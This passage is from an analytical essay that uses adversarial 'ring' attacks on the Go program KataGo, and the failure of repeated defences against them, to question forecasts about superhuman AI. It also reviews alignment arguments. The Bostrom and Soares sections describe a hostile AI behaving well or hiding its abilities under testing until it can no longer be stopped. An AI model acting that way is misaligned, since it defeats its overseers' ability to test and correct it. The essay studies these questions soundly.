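The extra practice did not make the program steadily harder to beat. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, the attack on the December 2023 version won 27% of games at 65,536 visits. A new attack on the May 2024 version won twice as often with the same amount of search.

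The nine-round defence alternately trained an attacker and a defender. By the end, the defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it. KataGo's network builds up its assessment of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer suspected that this prevents it from following a large ring all the way round. The transformer was a test of this explanation, because transformers can compare distant points directly, but the transformer failed as well. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the training method, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore such positions.

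The forum thread *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asks whether KataGo has one or two bugs that more training could remove, or so many errors that someone can always find a new attack. The evidence so far is mixed. Nearly all the reliable attacks used some form of ring, which suggests a single flaw. But training on some rings didn't protect against others, though people find them all about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

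### Is there a single scale for intelligence?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that intelligence is not a quantity, though attempts to say where intuition about AI fails often treat it as one that might pass some threshold. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, equally reasonable formula would give a very different answer.

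They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few humans would make. So they think a bizarre error doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. Equally, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system has broad ability.

The ring attack shows that a single scale can fail even within one board game. But Elo ratings still work well for ordinary opponents, so a composite score can be useful even if its weights are arbitrary. How much the score leaves out depends on how closely different abilities are correlated. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation between language models on a set of common benchmarks. A single scale is therefore far from arbitrary for those benchmarks, though they are a narrow sample of what people might want from AI.

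In any case, the argument counts only against a single limit for everything. Chiral effective theory has a different breakdown scale for each quantity, and physicists estimate them one at a time. Someone could similarly look for the limit of intuition about one kind of task, but that would not provide the general answer about "superhuman AI" that people arguing about Yudkowsky and Soares's book usually want.

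### Bounds on what an AI could do

In Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, the researcher Adam Shimi argues that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, lacks the known limits that other sciences rely on. An engineer designs a bridge for a known range of loads, and a cryptographer usually assumes a limit on the attacker's computing power. Nobody has found a comparable limit on how effectively an AI could change the world to suit its goals, apart from the laws of physics, which Shimi considers too loose to help. He says that researchers must find a solution that needs no limit, discover a limit, or impose one, and that merely assuming a convenient limit is "just a wish".

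He adds that nobody can yet study such a system directly, and that learning by trial and error would be dangerous because the first failure might be the last. Go has neither problem, since anyone can run KataGo and lose to it repeatedly without harm. An attacker can also only place a stone or pass. The defences still failed, so the conditions Shimi finds missing would not be enough by themselves.

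Go researchers can at least measure how hard a program is to beat. They divide the computing power an attack needs by the computing power that went into the program, which gives a dimensionless ratio. The ratio was 26% for the last attacker in the nine-round experiment and less than 5% for another attack on the same program, which worked only when the program searched little. Go programs have no rule comparable to the one in cryptography, where adding one bit to a key doubles an attacker's work.

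*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes the opposite case. Its author expects any superintelligence to obey the conservation of energy, so it would need power stations and some way of moving energy. If asked to make more paperclips, it would probably choose good equipment, cheap metal and factories near their supplies, as people do, but with fewer mistakes. AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games, yet it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts can follow most of its moves. It also lost 24 of 1,200 games to another chess program.

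Physics gives useful bounds for some questions but not for others. A steam plant that runs at 600 °C and releases heat at 27 °C cannot turn more than 66% of its heat into work. The best coal plants reach about 47%, so no intelligence could improve them by more than a factor of 1.4 at those temperatures. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries nearly 9,000 times as much power as humanity uses, so that limit rules out very little. Shimi is right about limits on overall power, but the limits on many particular machines are tight.

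The post also argues that skill can't make up for a large enough disadvantage. If a pawn is worth 200 rating points, then without its queen AlphaZero would play at about 1,500 points, and a grandmaster should beat it easily. Adding up points this way probably overstates the effect of losing the queen. Versions of the program Leela Chess Zero trained specifically to play without a queen have beaten titled players in fast games, which a 1,500-point player would hardly ever do. The general point may still hold, but it is hard to work out in advance how large the disadvantage must be.

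A commenter on the post objects that chess is a poor guide to richer domains. Perfect play at noughts and crosses contains no surprises, AlphaZero's chess contained a few, and Go programs changed the game more. If that pattern continues, we should expect AI to use less familiar methods outside games. Three games are weak evidence for a trend, but they are enough to cast doubt on a forecast based on chess alone.

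### Testing without a theory

Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, says AI researchers once tried to develop a theory of how minds work, but now mostly train enormous networks without understanding them. He thinks that without such a theory, people have little chance of aligning an AI smarter than themselves. Even with one, he argues, the first real test would come when an AI could seize power. He compares earlier tests to making a man mock dictator of a town to find out how he would rule a country. The man knows that the townspeople can still stop him, so his good behaviour shows little about what he would do with real power.

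Soares uses Newton's mechanics as a warning because its predictions were superb and only small anomalies, such as the one in Mercury's orbit, suggested that it would fail at very high speeds. The history of the Mercury anomaly fits this description.

The Go programs partly support him. Nobody had a theory that predicted the ring attack, and the most plausible explanation afterwards was wrong. But researchers found the flaw without one, by training a program to look for it. A commenter on Soares's post makes a similar point about the Wright brothers, who tested gliders, discovered that much of the published data on flight was wrong, and then collected their own. A search like this can find failures but cannot show that none are left, since each defended Go program looked safe until somebody trained a new attacker.

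Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* raises a different worry, that some arguments about superintelligence would make any amount of testing worthless. Danaher starts from an old problem for believers in a good and all-powerful God: some suffering seems to serve no purpose. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons we can't understand, so we can't conclude that it serves none. Critics say this undermines ordinary moral judgment as well, because someone who finds an injured child in the woods could no longer be sure that helping is right.

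Danaher sees the same reasoning in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that testing an AI in a sealed simulation may not reveal whether it is safe, because a hostile AI could behave well, or hide its abilities, until nobody could stop it. By that reasoning, Danaher says, a self-driving car might already be waiting for that moment. One can reject the argument as absurd, or accept it and conclude that all AI research should stop. Danaher leaves that choice open and asks how likely a scenario must be before it deserves attention.

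Suppose we think a new system has a 10% chance of being hostile, and that a harmless system never fails a test. If a hostile system would fail 1% of tests, then passing 300 tests in a row lowers the 10% to about 0.5%. If it would fail only one test in 100,000, the figure stays at almost 10%. Testing is therefore worth little if hostile systems almost never fail, but Bostrom's argument doesn't make it worthless in general. To measure how often hostile systems fail, researchers would need systems they already knew to be hostile.

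In Go, people can test the claim that a program's move has a hidden reason. A professional who thinks AlphaGo's 37th move must have some purpose can play on from that position and find out. Someone who assumed that KataGo's failure to respond to the ring around its stones also had a good hidden reason would have been wrong, and would have seen this a few moves later when KataGo lost the stones.

### Where games mislead

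KataGo's network learned from more than 50 million games, each with stated rules and a definite result. Such feedback makes it easy to meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition. A government deciding whether to follow an AI's economic advice would get one outcome, years later, and economists would disagree about what caused it.

Even in Go, the result can depend on the scoring rules. The early-pass attack won under the rules for computer Go, but human players would normally have removed the doomed stones and given KataGo the win. Outside games there is often no agreed way to score a result, and a capable system might be able to influence how people score it.

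An Elo rating also comes from many games against other rated players. The first AI to surpass people at running a company or planning a war would have no such record, so nobody could look up how much better it was than people.

Predicting a result without predicting the moves also requires knowing what the player is trying to do. The rules of chess define the goal, so anyone can predict that AlphaZero will try to checkmate its opponent. If the program had some other aim, such as keeping its knights on the board as long as possible, we could no longer use the same rating gap to predict who would win. Soares expects that training would give an advanced AI strange aims that its developers did not choose. If he is right, we could be sure that it would achieve its aims and still have no idea what the result would be.
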